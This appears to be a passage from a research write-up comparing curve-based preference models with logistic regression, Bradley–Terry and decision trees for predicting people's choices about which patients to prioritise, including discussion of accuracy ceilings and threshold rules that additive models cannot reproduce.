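The curves clearly outperformed logistic regression on the simulated choices, which did follow the rules, but by one point at most on real people's choices. The low Bradley–Terry scores are puzzling, because in its usual form with weighted features the model is the same as logistic regression. The difference probably comes from how the team implemented the two.

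Real people may not use these rules as often as the interviews suggest, or the models may already be too close to the highest achievable accuracy for the rules to improve their scores. People in these studies contradicted themselves 10% to 18% of the time on some repeated comparisons. Most other comparisons were probably easier, but a model with 90% accuracy may still have little room to improve.

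The curves can still suggest patterns that a list of weights would hide. For one participant in Study One, they showed a large step between zero and one dependent and a much smaller step between one and two. Years of life gained mattered only for patients without dependents. The curve model predicted 78% of this person's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. A two-point difference for one person is weak evidence that the participant actually used this rule.

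One common rule from the interviews does not fit this model either. Seven participants said they disregarded small differences between patients. Suppose someone ignores a two-year gap in waiting time but not a four-year one. They would treat patients who have waited five and seven years as equal on that feature, and do the same for seven and nine years, but favour the patient with nine years over the one with five. A model that scores each patient separately cannot reproduce these choices, because the two ties force it to give all three patients the same value for waiting time. Asking the same person about each of the three pairs several times, with everything else equal, would show whether they decide this way.
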